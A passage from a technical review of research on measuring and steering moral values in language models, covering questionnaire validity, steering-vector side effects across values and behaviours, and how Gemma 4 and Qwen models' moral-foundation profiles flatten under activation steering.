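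The effect is consistent but modest. For loyalty, the weakest foundation, a random loyalty post outscored a random non-moral post about 56% of the time in the median base model, compared with 50% by chance. For authority, the strongest, the figure was 61%. Yu and colleagues also took each result from the layer with the widest gap, which inflates it. The evidence supports their claim that models learn the foundations from text alone, but the effect is too small to read a model's loyalty from one passage, so a sentinel based on projections would need to average over many texts.

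Post-training (the instruction tuning and related training that turns a base model into an assistant) changed these directions unevenly. The distance for care grew by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the distance for purity grew by 0.25 in Mistral-7B, but all five distances shrank in Qwen2.5-7B. Post-training also made the directions more reliable in the Llama models. In the 8B version, the share of layers where moral posts scored lower than non-moral ones fell from 33% to 4%. A projection that works in one model may therefore be weaker, or even have the wrong sign, in a closely related model.

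The directions also do not fall into the two groups that Moral Foundations Theory describes. Loyalty and authority lay close together in all 14 models, with distances of 0.06 to 0.27. Fairness was nearer to authority than to care in 12 models, and purity stood apart from the rest in 12. Authority is a poor sentinel for a loyalty vector because the models barely separate the two. Purity groups with loyalty in the human data but is much further from it in most of these models.

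Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the activations of a Llama-3.1 model to sort sentences into ten classes, a virtue and a vice for each foundation. At the best layer, it was right 65.6% of the time. The sentences contained words from a dictionary of moral terms, such as "compassion" or "apathy", so a probe could do well by detecting vocabulary, and the result may be less strong than it looks beside the Reddit result. Probes trained in English and Chinese transferred unevenly between the two languages. The Chinese probe for care worked better on English than the English one did on Chinese, while the reverse held for the virtue side of purity. A researcher who steers in Norwegian therefore cannot assume that an English probe will measure the same value.

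Projections show how a model represents a text about loyalty, not how much weight loyalty has in its judgements. They also can't confirm a steering effect at the layer where the researcher adds the vector. If v has unit length, adding αv to an activation raises its projection onto v by α, whatever the model goes on to do. The useful readings for detecting breakdown come from later layers and from untargeted directions.

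### Questionnaire scores and the replies a model would give

A questionnaire score is interesting mainly because it might indicate what a model does elsewhere. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested whether it does by comparing two kinds of profile for eight open models. One came from standard questionnaires, including the 40-item and 21-item versions of Schwartz's values questionnaire. The other came from 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies. In an earlier study, 681 people rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing a value if those ratings correlated at 0.30 or more with people's scores on that value.

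Song and colleagues calculated how probable each model found each reply. A value's score was the average log-probability of the replies that expressed it:

score(c) = mean over requests s of [mean over replies r expressing c of log P(r | s)]

The two questionnaires ranked the ten values similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. Their correlations with the reply profile were much lower, at 0.31 for the longer questionnaire and 0.28 for the shorter. The connection was stronger in people, whose questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they would identify with.

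A model that consistently values security should give similar scores to different security items. On the 40-item questionnaire, the value an item belonged to explained 53% of the variation in scores, against 23% expected by chance. For the reply probabilities, it explained no more than expected by chance. Human ratings of the same replies did show some grouping by value, so a lack of structure in the replies doesn't fully explain this result.

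Song and colleagues suspected that models answer questionnaires consistently because they can tell what each item measures. The models did well when asked whether a questionnaire item measured a given value or trait (average F1 scores, which combine missed and false identifications, of 0.69 to 0.83) and very badly when asked the same about the replies (0.09). The researchers then rewrote the items to remove the obvious cues, for example changing "Is talkative" to a description of someone who carries on a conversation after everyone else has run out of topics. The share of variation that the trait explained fell from 49% to 24% on a personality questionnaire. On the values questionnaire, the share fell only from 53% to 43%, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.078). Recognition therefore explains a good part of the consistency on personality items and plausibly, though less certainly, part of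 it on values items.

The effects of instruction tuning fit the same account. In four pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised the share that the value explained from 42% to 61% on the original items but made no difference on the rewritten items.

The persona test matters most for steering. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as a member of one of eight groups, such as women, people over 80 or people on the political right. They used cosine similarity to compare the resulting shift across the ten values with the real differences between those groups in the European Social Survey. Cosine similarity is 1 when two shifts have the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

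| Measure | Similarity to the human differences | Values that moved in the human direction |
|---|---|---|
| 40-item questionnaire | 0.60 | 62 of 80 |
| 21-item questionnaire | 0.47 | 55 of 80 |
| Reply probabilities | −0.03 | 40 of 80 |

The personas changed the reply probabilities, but in directions unrelated to how the groups differ. On the questionnaires, the shifts were more than three times as large as the human ones, relative to how much the values differ within a profile. A model told to be 85 years old exaggerates the traits of an 85-year-old when it fills in a form, but the replies it makes more probable show no sign of the same shift.

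This study scored fixed replies, not freely written text. The probability of a whole reply depends heavily on its length, style and vocabulary, which could hide a real effect of values. The gap between the methods remained when Song and colleagues corrected for length, but they couldn't correct for every other difference between replies. The result is stronger evidence that questionnaire shifts don't always carry over than that they never do.

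Jung and colleagues, who did use written text, reached a similar conclusion. They asked models for advice on 227 moral dilemmas and had GPT-4o judge whether the advice upheld the moral foundation at stake. Models that scored high on the questionnaire's purity items showed little or no tendency to give purer advice. Yet the questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. For example, models with higher authority scores also scored higher on a scale of benevolent sexism. This looks like the method effect that Campbell and Fiske described.

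In the fine-tuning experiment by Nie and colleagues, by contrast, most of the rating changes carried over to verdicts on everyday quarrels, though such verdicts are closer to survey answers than advice is. Each experiment needs a second measure to determine whether a vector behaves more like fine-tuning or like a persona.

### Cognitive phantoms

If a score doesn't predict replies or advice, it may not measure a trait at all. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two personality questionnaires to 365 people, and about 400 times to each of three OpenAI GPT models. Factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that rise and fall together, recovered most of the expected traits in the people but found mostly arbitrary groups in the models. In each of the two models they could analyse, the largest group consisted almost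 entirely of reverse-scored items, where agreement indicates less of the trait. This suggests the models' answers varied more with the direction of the wording than with the subject.

GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, which might have alarmed a safety researcher who looked only at average scores. But its scores on the dark traits rose with its scores on honesty and humility (a correlation of about 0.4), whereas in people these scores were negatively correlated (between −0.33 and −0.57). Peereboom and colleagues call such apparent traits "cognitive phantoms."

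They acknowledge a weakness in their method, which treats repeated answers from one model as if they came from different people. Those answers differ only through random sampling, so there may have been no real differences for the factors to capture. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, avoided this by comparing 50 models on 45 questionnaires. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the scores, even though the questionnaires covered subjects as different as empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty. Models high on this component tended to agree with items about inner experience and disagree with socially desirable ones. But these two item properties and four others explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were tied to the component, so much of what it reflects is still unknown.

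Those are differences between models, and steering might not move a single model along the same line. If it did, scores on many questionnaires would change together for a reason unrelated to the value a researcher targeted.

In the Norwegian study, a persona describing an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate on the reversed scale from about 30% to about 98%. Any difference between its reversed-scale scores before and after the persona therefore mixes a change in the profile with a change in whether the model was following the scale. Andersen and Dichas call this a concrete case of a cognitive phantom.

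A questionnaire sentinel is open to the same confusion. Gemma 4's near-maximum answers on care before steering may partly reflect a trained habit of agreeing with items that are recognisably about kindness. A loyalty vector could weaken that habit without making the model's advice less kind. The care score would then fall even though the model had not broken down or changed its values in any way a user would notice. The habit could also survive steering and hold the care score steady while the advice got worse. Passing the attention check before steering does not rule out either case. Researchers would need to repeat the check at every dose and in both scale orders, and score some written replies at the same doses.

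## Which untargeted values move when steering works

Gemma 4's care score fell by 7.7 points when Andersen and Dichas steered the model towards loyalty. How worrying this drop is depends on how steering towards loyalty changes the care score of a model that still answers properly. Predictions of this change can come from people's scores, psychological theory or measurements on steered models, and they sometimes differ.

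### Predictions from people's scores

The Norwegian sample gives the simplest prediction. Suppose one group of people scores 5.7 points higher on loyalty than another, which is how far the vector raised Gemma 4's score. The correlation r between loyalty and another foundation then gives the difference to expect on that foundation:

expected difference = r × (standard deviation of the other foundation / standard deviation of loyalty) × 5.7

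For care, this is 0.37 × (4.2 / 4.6) × 5.7, or about 1.9 points. The table gives the same calculation for the other foundations, using the correlations and standard deviations that Andersen and Dichas report.

| Foundation | Correlation with loyalty | Expected difference | Change in steered Gemma 4 | Correlation with loyalty after subtracting each person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.37 | +1.9 | −7.7 | −0.46 |
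| Fairness | 0.30 | +1.4 | −7.8 | −0.44 |
| Authority | 0.67 | +3.7 | rose | 0.15 |
| Purity | 0.64 | +4.0 | rose | −0.04 |

On raw scores, the falls in care and fairness go against the human pattern. But raw scores also reflect how highly a person rates things in general, which pushes all the correlations up. The last column removes this effect by subtracting each person's average across the five foundations, so the scores show priorities. Loyalty then correlates negatively with care and fairness. Subtracting the average always makes some correlations negative (about −0.25 on average with five foundations), but loyalty's correlations with care and fairness are clearly below that level, and its correlation with authority is clearly above it.

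Very loyal Norwegians therefore rate care a little higher than other people do, but rank it lower among their own concerns. A loyalty vector that worked might well lower care's rank in a model. An absolute drop of nearly eight points is harder to explain this way, because the human data gives no evidence that loyal people rate care lower. However, the data compares different people, and one person whose loyalty changed might show a different pattern.

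The Norwegian data also show that the questionnaire provides few independent warning signs. Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how consistently the items in a scale measure the same thing, is only 0.62 to 0.72 for the five foundations. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas estimates what the correlation would be without this imprecision. This raises the correlation between care and fairness from 0.61 to about 0.97, and the one between loyalty and authority from 0.67 to about 0.96. The correction is rough, but it suggests that the questionnaire separates two broad concerns much better than it separates five, so a fall in both care and fairness is closer to one warning than to two.

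Fairness and authority correlate at only 0.08, the lowest correlation in the sample. In people, a 5.7-point difference in authority goes with a difference of about 0.4 points in fairness, which would make fairness an excellent warning sign when authority is steered. It may be a poor one in language models, because most of the models Yu and colleagues tested represent fairness as closer to authority than to care.

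### The harm-based objection

These predictions assume that the foundations are separate concerns. Harm-based views of morality, such as the theory of dyadic morality that Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray defended in 2018, deny this. According to their theory, people condemn even a purity violation with no obvious victim because they see suffering in it.

If a model's moral judgements all depend on one sense of harm, a vector that strengthens that sense should raise every foundation. Care, the foundation closest to harm, should rarely fall while the others rise, so a fall in care under loyalty steering would suggest either that the model is breaking down or that the vector doesn't capture the moral content of loyalty. If the foundations are separate, the same fall could be a trade-off between care and loyalty.

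The Norwegian correlations count against the simplest version of the harm-based view. If one underlying quantity produced all five scores, the correlations would follow a pattern in which

r(care, fairness) × r(loyalty, authority) = r(care, loyalty) × r(fairness, authority)

The left side is 0.61 × 0.67, or 0.41. The right side is 0.37 × 0.08, or 0.03. With 1,282 respondents, this gap is too large to be due to chance.

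Defenders of the harm-based view can reasonably reply that the questionnaire measures which principles people endorse, and that two people who both judge by harm may disagree about who is harmed. Someone who sees disloyalty as an injury to the community will score high on loyalty without having a second kind of moral sense. So although the correlations rule out a single score for everyone, the same process could still be behind each judgement.

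The separable directions that Yu and colleagues found are also limited evidence for pluralism, because a model could represent harm to a group and harm to an individual in different directions. They acknowledge that it is unclear how their structure maps onto dyadic morality. A more direct test would steer a model towards each foundation in turn and score all five each time, but Yu and colleagues scored only the foundation that matched the vector. The most complete test of this kind for values uses Schwartz's framework instead.

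### Twenty values on a circle

Abootorabi and colleagues placed 20 values at equal intervals around the circle, 18 degrees apart. The list, which Kiesel and colleagues published in 2022, adds objectivity to the 19 values of Schwartz's revised theory. If two values are k steps apart by the shorter route, the similarity to expect between their steering vectors is

expected similarity = cos(18° × k)

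The table shows this for achievement.

| Value compared with achievement | Steps apart | Angle | Expected similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power: dominance | 1 | 18° | 0.95 |
| Security: personal | 4 | 72° | 0.31 |
| Security: societal | 5 | 90° | 0 |
| Tradition | 6 | 108° | −0.31 |
| Universalism: concern | 8 | 144° | −0.81 |
| Benevolence: dependability | 10 | 180° | −1 |

Equal spacing is an idealisation, since human questionnaire data fit the circle only approximately. Still, the formula gives a prediction for all 190 pairs of values before anyone steers a model.

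To test it, Abootorabi and colleagues took 200 questions for each value, each with one answer that expressed the value and one neutral answer. They built the 20 vectors, subtracted the average vector from each, scaled the results to length one and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. Subtracting the average removes any component that all 20 vectors share, which might be a general preference for answers that appeal to some value over answers that appeal to none. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether pairs with a higher expected similarity also had a higher measured similarity.

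The comparison covered two ways of making a steering vector. Difference-based methods use the difference between the model's activations for the two kinds of answer. The simplest, contrastive activation addition (CAA), averages the differences. SAS does this after splitting the activations into sparse features, SphericalSteer rotates the activation towards the value instead of adding to it, and ODESteer moves it along a curved path. Output-optimized methods start from the answers. OPT and BiPO search for a vector that makes the model prefer the desired answer, and COLD-Steer imitates the effect of one small training step.

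| Method | Type | Match with the circle, base model | Match, instruction-tuned model | Gain on the target value, base model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | difference-based | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| CAA | difference-based | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | difference-based | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | difference-based | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| BiPO | output-optimized | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
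| OPT | output-optimized | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | output-optimized | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |
| No steering (raw activations) | – | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |

On Qwen3.5-9B, OPT raised the target value about as much as SAS did, but its vectors had almost no relation to the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues explain that an output-optimized method can produce any direction that changes the answer, whether or not the model uses that direction to represent the value. A researcher who checked only the target score would not notice this difference between the methods.

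A correlation of 0.51 leaves most of the variation in similarity unexplained. The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹³, also overstates the certainty, because it treats the 190 pairs as independent even though each vector appears in 19 of them. Most of the examples came from arguments that annotators could label with several values. If annotators often gave two neighbouring values to the same argument, the vectors for those values would be similar partly because they share examples. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured arguments with a single label, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA. The correlation for raw activations fell too, so the new sample may explain part of the drop, and the gap between the two kinds of method remained.

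Larger models matched the circle better. With CAA, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter version, and from 0.13 in the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 0.41 in the 12-billion-parameter version. Instruction tuning weakened the match for all seven methods, so the circle is a less reliable guide for choosing sentinels in instruction-tuned models, which are the ones most people use.

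### The transfer matrix

Similar vectors don't guarantee similar effects, so Abootorabi and colleagues also measured behaviour. They steered the model towards each value and tested it on questions about each of the others. An entry in the resulting 20 × 20 matrix is the change in how often the model chose the answer expressing value B when steered towards value A:

T[A, B] = rate under steering towards A − rate without steering

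Some vectors are strong and raise almost everything, and some values are easy to raise with any vector. To remove both effects, the researchers centred the matrix by its row and column means. In the usual form of this correction, the overall mean goes back in so that it isn't subtracted twice:

T_res[A, B] = T[A, B] − mean of row A − mean of column B + overall mean

In this example with invented numbers, A is achievement and B is dependability, which are directly opposite each other on the circle. Steering towards achievement raises the rate for dependability from 60% to 63%, so T is +3 points. The achievement vector raises other values by 5 points on average, other vectors raise dependability by 4 points on average, and the overall mean is 3 points. The corrected value is 3 − 5 − 4 + 3 = −3. Dependability rose, but by 3 points less than would be expected from the strength of the vector and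 how easily dependability rises.

The transfer score then multiplies each corrected value by its expected similarity and averages over all 380 ordered pairs:

transfer score = (1/380) × sum of T_res[A, B] × cos(18° × k)

The example contributes (−3) × (−1) = +3 to the sum, which counts in favour of the theory. If a neighbour such as dominance rose three points more than expected, it would contribute 3 × 0.95 = 2.85.

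When Abootorabi and colleagues write that steering suppresses opposing values, they therefore mean suppression relative to this baseline. The theory can be right about a model even if every raw score rises. Similarly, in the Norwegian data, a conflict between loyalty and care appeared only in scores taken relative to each person's average. A researcher monitoring a sentinel value has to choose in advance between its raw score and its score relative to the other values, because a working intervention can raise one and lower the other.

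Difference-based methods had clearly higher transfer scores than output-optimized ones, which stayed near zero. Another measure scores how steadily the average corrected change declines from neighbouring values to opposite ones, regardless of the size of the effects, with 1 for a perfect decline. Difference-based methods scored 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen3.5-9B and 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama-3.1-8B, while output-optimized methods scored 0.08 to 0.20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama.

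The methods are harder to compare on Llama than on Qwen. On Llama, three of the difference-based methods raised the target value by 18 to 20 points, about three times as much as OPT or BiPO, so their side effects may follow the circle more clearly only because they steered harder. Across both models and all seven methods, the transfer score correlated at 0.84 with the match with the circle and at 0.78 with the gain on the target. With only 14 data points, that difference is too small to show which matters more.

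How a researcher builds the vector therefore affects how strongly an unexpected movement suggests breakdown. With CAA, it would be mildly surprising for an opposing value to rise relative to the rest. With OPT, this would happen about half the time even when the model is working well, so the circle would be useless for detecting breakdown.

### From moral foundations to other frameworks

The moral foundations allow a coarser version of the same test. Abootorabi and colleagues built vectors for six foundations and compared their similarity within and between the individualizing and binding groups. With difference-based methods, cosine similarity was 0.04 to 0.10 higher within groups than between them. With output-optimized methods, the difference was near zero or negative. The vectors therefore reflect the two groups to some extent, but only faintly.

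Yu and colleagues also tested whether a moral vector changes answers on questionnaires from other frameworks. In their main experiment, they used seven doses, from −20% to +20% of the typical size of the activations at the steered layer. The target's MFQ-2 score changed almost linearly with the dose in 68 of 70 cases, meaning that the slope was positive and a straight line explained at least 90% of the variation. The exceptions were care and authority in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B.

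A close fit to a straight line is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scores come directly from answer probabilities, with no random noise, and almost any smooth response looks straight over a small enough range of doses. The size of the effect also varied greatly. At the largest dose, the reported slope corresponds to a change of about 0.5 points on the five-point scale for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, but less than 0.03 points for its base version.

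Foundations also differ in how strongly they respond to steering. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, authority rose less than a fifth as much as care did per unit of dose. Equal gains in both would require more than five times the dose for authority, which would presumably disturb the rest of the profile more. A change in a sentinel is therefore easier to interpret if the dose is known than if only the target's gain is known.

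For the test on other questionnaires, Yu and colleagues used a different vector, the mean activation for care scenarios minus the mean for authority scenarios. They chose the layer based on how steering there changed the gap between care and authority on the MFQ-2. While steering at that layer, they gave the model a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and one question about its political views. Research on people suggests that a push towards care should raise universalism and benevolence, lower tradition and conformity, and make the political answer more liberal.

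Yu and colleagues checked six outcomes on Schwartz's questionnaire (these four values and two broader groupings) in each of the 14 models. The direction was right in 64 of 84 cases, or 76%. The cases aren't independent, because each broader grouping includes values already on the list, and because the researchers subtracted the model's average rating, so a rise in some values forces a fall in others. Any movement in the right direction counted, however small, and the slope for benevolence in the base Qwen2.5-14B was only 0.001.

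Most of the failures were in four models (the base Mistral-7B, both versions of Qwen3-30B and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B), where only 6 of 24 outcomes went in the predicted direction. In the other ten models, 58 of 60 did. Yu and colleagues note that steering had already worked poorly on these four models in the main experiment.

The probability example earlier in the report assumed that sound models move against the predicted pattern in 5% of runs. Two failures in 60 (about 3%) is close to that rate, but 18 in 24 (75%) would make a movement against the pattern worthless as an alarm. A human-based prediction that works well in a model that steers well may therefore fail completely in a model that steers poorly, so it would be sensible to check first how the targeted value responds.

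Results were much worse for the political question, where the answer moved in the predicted direction in only 4 of 14 models. In four instruction-tuned models, it did not move noticeably. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the noise of a single question and to training that discourages models from stating political views. Such training cannot explain every case, because the two base Llama models had none and still became slightly more conservative when steered towards care. Relying on a sentinel measured by a single question is risky, even when good human evidence supports it.

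At these doses, the 11 models that Yu and colleagues tested lost at most 2.25 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Schwartz's values therefore moved without a general loss of ability, although a knowledge test could miss a failure specific to moral questions.

### Side effects across 67 behaviours

The experiments on values provide better evidence of the direction of side effects than of their frequency. The best evidence of frequency comes from Ong and colleagues, who studied 67 behaviours of AI assistants, such as empathy, caution about numbers and strictness in refusing requests. These behaviours are not moral values, but the researchers made a serious effort to keep the steered models working.

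Earlier studies had found individual side effects. Ong and colleagues cite one in which making a model more concise also made it appear less expert, and several, including the benchmark SteeringControl (since renamed SteeringSafety), in which steering weakened safety behaviours such as refusal. Such studies usually cover a few effects that the researchers thought to look for, whereas Ong and colleagues measured every pair of values.

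Their range of clean doses for each vector was the widest at which every sampled text passed two checks. An unsteered copy of the model could find the text at most 20% harder to predict than normal, as measured by perplexity, and at least 30% of its content had to be non-repetitive. Within this range they chose five doses, generated four answers to each prompt at each dose, and had another model score all the answers on the 67 behaviours. They then fitted a line for each prompt and averaged the slopes:

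M[A, B] = average change in behaviour B per unit of steering towards A

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, depending on the model. A typical vector changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides its target. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed 9. The largest effect on that model came from a vector for explaining policies clearly, which raised initiative by 1.09 points on a four-point scale. Some of the remaining pairs may have had effects smaller than about 0.1 points, which the experiment could not detect.

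These figures suggest that it was realistic to assume, in the probability example, that a sentinel moves in 40% of sound runs. The match is only approximate because Ong and colleagues averaged over 96 prompts, so they could detect smaller movements than a single questionnaire run could.

The text checks don't prove that the models were fully sound, since fluent text can still ignore the question. The consistency of the results is more reassuring. When Ong and colleagues split the prompts in half and rebuilt the matrix from each half, the two matrices correlated at 0.73 to 0.86, and at least 99% of the 100 largest effects had the same direction in both. Most effects also grew roughly in proportion to the dose. A model whose answers no longer depended on the question would be unlikely to produce such a specific and repeatable pattern.

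The check with random directions is less thorough than the rest. It found a shift of about 0.007 points at 7.5 times the normal dose, but covered only six combinations and used one random seed. The result suggests that an arbitrary disturbance has little effect on these behaviours, though some random directions could still have a large effect.

The models took more initiative, gave more examples and explained more background at the elaborate end of the pattern that accounts for about 64% of the variation. The pattern remained after Ong and colleagues removed the statistical effect of length from the scores, so it isn't explained by the judge preferring long answers. Overlap between the behaviours' definitions doesn't explain it either, because the strongest pattern in unsteered text accounted for only about 9% to 10% of the variation.

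A shared shift of this size can therefore occur in a model that is still writing good text. When dozens of scores moved together in these experiments, the model had usually started giving more explanation, or less, although a researcher might naturally suspect a general failure. The shared shift doesn't account for everything, because about half of the significant effects remained mostly intact when the researchers removed it.

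Some behaviours in the matrix are also more easily disturbed than others. Differences between the measured behaviours explained 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of the effects, compared with 5% to 15% for differences between the vectors. A behaviour that moves under almost any vector is a poor warning sign, because its movement is weak evidence about the particular intervention. The equivalent test for moral values would be to steer a model in many unrelated directions and see which foundation scores move least.

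### Effects that run in opposite directions

The correlation between two values across people is symmetric, and so is the angle between them on Schwartz's circle. Both therefore predict that steering towards loyalty has the same effect on care as steering towards care has on loyalty. But Ong and colleagues found that, among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

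All 39 of these reversals on Gemma-3-4B passed a stricter test that required both effects to be significant in the observed direction, as did 89 of 90 on Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 on Qwen2.5-7B, so they were not simply noise. No symmetric measure can predict both effects in such a pair. Cosine similarity between two vectors, the usual check before steering, is symmetric. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best variant Ong and colleagues tried reached 23%.

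Their alternative treats the two behaviours differently. It needs the steering vector v for behaviour A, a probe r that recognises behaviour B in the activations of a later layer, and a matrix W that estimates how a change at the steered layer carries through to that later layer. The forecast is

predicted effect of A on B = (W v_A) · r_B

The forecast for the reverse effect uses B's vector and A's probe, so it can have the opposite sign. The researchers trained W and the probes only on unsteered text, so they could write down the forecasts before steering anything. They then left out each behaviour in turn and compared its forecasts with the measured effects.

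Among the 10% of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The older check, cosine similarity, was right in 66% to 75% of its own top predictions, and the difference between the two methods was too small to be certain on any of the three models. But the new method was better at ranking all the side effects of a vector, and it can make predictions for behaviours that have no working steering vector.

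It was also much more accurate for large effects. When one of its top predictions turned out to be among the largest measured effects, it got the direction right 90% to 97% of the time. But its top predictions included only about a fifth of the large effects, so most large effects would have come without a confident warning.

Predicting how moral values will move may require a separate forecast for each model. Abootorabi and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues that mapped how values influence one another inside language models. The resulting networks differed from the human value network, but using them to guide steering reduced side effects. A prediction taken from the model itself may therefore be a better baseline for a sentinel than one taken from people.

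The earlier probability example shows roughly how much such a forecast would help. Suppose that the sentinel moves in 40% of sound runs and that the forecast gets the direction wrong in a quarter of those. The sentinel then moves against the forecast in 10% of sound runs, or 80 of the 800. If it also does so in 140 of the 200 broken runs, such a movement raises the probability of breakdown from 20% to 64%, compared with 36% for a movement in any direction. More than a third of the alarms would still come from models that were working normally.

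## How a moral profile flattens under activation steering

A forecast of side effects helps to detect breakdown only if a broken model's scores differ from the forecast. Andersen and Dichas provide an unusually detailed example of what a moral profile looks like when steering goes wrong. They pushed six models towards the same moral positions by two methods, persona prompts and activation steering. The personas moved the scores a long way in the intended direction, while the steering vectors mostly brought the five foundation scores closer together.

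### Persona prompts

To test whether a prompt could move a profile at all, Andersen and Dichas wrote one persona for each group of foundations. The individualizing persona puts the protection of vulnerable people and fair treatment above rules and group interests. The binding persona values loyalty to family and community, respect for institutions, and what earlier generations built. Each model answered the questionnaire as both characters, and the researchers added up two differences:

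contrast = (binding foundations as the binding persona − binding foundations as the individualizing persona) + (individualizing foundations as the individualizing persona − individualizing foundations as the binding persona)

Each term in the contrast uses the average score of a group of foundations. Because scores run from 6 to 36, the largest possible contrast is 60. The measured contrast was 32.6 for Gemma 4, 21.9 for Qwen3-14B and 20.0 for Qwen3-8B, the three models that passed the attention check on the normal scale. It was about 11.5 for NorMistral-11B-Thinking, 1.8 for NorMistral-7B and 0.4 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

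The questionnaire can detect a large moral difference in the first three models, so a flat profile from one of them isn't simply a fault of the questionnaire. But the personas are an easy test because they name the values that the questionnaire items measure, and a model could do well by matching words. Each persona also covers a whole group of values, so the result doesn't show that a prompt can raise loyalty without raising authority.

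### Steering with one pair of sentences

For activation steering, Andersen and Dichas built the loyalty vector from two Norwegian sentences, one whose speaker is deeply loyal to family, group and country and will never let them down, and one whose speaker betrays all three without hesitation. They took the difference between the two sentences' average activations at layer 15 and added it at every token, with a coefficient of 5 or −5. They built two more vectors, one for each group of foundations, from a sentence that affirms the group's values and one that denies them.

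The loyalty vector nearly eliminated the differences between foundations in both of the larger Qwen models. At +5, all five scores were within 0.13 points of one another, and at −5 they were within 0.04. Each score is the total of six items, so the model almost certainly gave nearly every item the same average answer.

Qwen3-14B's foundation scores fell to about 8.8 with the individualizing vector and about 7.0 with the binding vector, close to the minimum of 6. It would be strange if pushing towards protecting the vulnerable and pushing towards loyalty and tradition both removed the model's moral values, although that would also lower every score. Both vectors may instead contain the difference between affirming and denying a statement, since both came from a sentence and its negation.

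Andersen and Dichas also increased the dose of the binding vector on NorMistral-7B. The model gave four distinct answers across the items at a dose of 5, two at 15 and one at 20. They take this gradual loss as a sign that the collapse is not an artefact of tuning. However, an excessive dose would produce the same pattern, and they tried nothing below 5. NorMistral-7B had also failed the attention check before any steering, so its answers may not have reflected the questions even before they lost their variety.

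### Gemma 4 steered in both directions

Gemma 4's scores still differed somewhat between foundations, which makes its results more informative than those of the Qwen models. The table gives its scores in every steered run, all on the normal scale. The gap is the average of care and fairness minus the average of the three binding foundations.

| Run | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Gap | d² |
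|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 11.0 | 5.42 |
| Loyalty vector, +5 | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | −3.4 | 5.67 |
| Loyalty vector, −5 | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 4.2 | 1.87 |
| Individualizing vector, +5 | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 | −0.2 | 8.34 |
| Binding vector, +5 | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 | −2.3 | 8.65 |
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 5.7 | 0 |

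The loyalty vector at +5 raised authority and purity more than it raised loyalty. The other vectors did worse. The individualizing vector came from a sentence about protecting vulnerable people, but it lowered care by 6.1 points and raised loyalty by 6.5 points, more than the loyalty vector did. The binding vector slightly lowered all three foundations it was supposed to raise. The persona formula gives a contrast of 2.1 for these last two steered runs, compared with 32.6 for the personas in the same model.

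Care fell in all four steered runs, even when the vector pointed towards betrayal or towards care itself. If a researcher had steered only towards loyalty, the fall might have looked like a trade-off between the group and the individual.

Comparing the +5 and −5 runs gives a rough way to separate the two kinds of change. If a vector carries a moral meaning and the response is roughly linear, reversing its sign should reverse its effect. Damage from a large disturbance may look much the same in either direction. The two parts are

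part that follows the sign = (score at +5 − score at −5) / 2

part common to both signs = (score at +5 + score at −5) / 2 − unsteered score

| Foundation | Unsteered | Average of the +5 and −5 runs | Change common to both signs | Change that follows the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 34.7 | 28.45 | −6.25 | −1.45 |
| Fairness | 34.7 | 28.30 | −6.40 | −1.40 |
| Loyalty | 24.2 | 27.55 | +3.35 | +2.35 |
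| Authority | 22.1 | 27.90 | +5.80 | +2.50 |
| Purity | 24.7 | 28.45 | +3.75 | +2.15 |

The averages of the two runs are almost flat, spanning 0.9 points compared with 12.6 for the unsteered scores. The test for beta change described earlier also shows this flattening, since a line fitted from the unsteered scores to these averages has a slope of only 0.04. High scores fell and low scores rose, converging near their old average of about 28.1, or 4.7 per item. Because the overall average hardly changed, a growing tendency to agree with everything can't explain the flattening.

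About four fifths of the fall in care occurs whichever way the vector points. The part of the effect that depends on the vector's sign is much smaller, but it fits what one would expect from a push towards loyalty, with the binding foundations rising by about 2.3 points and the individualizing ones falling by about 1.4. A push towards higher digits can't produce this pattern alone, because it would move all five scores the same way. But the effect isn't specific to loyalty, since authority moved slightly more than loyalty did. Steering seems to cause a small shift from individualizing to binding concerns, along with a much larger flattening of the profile.

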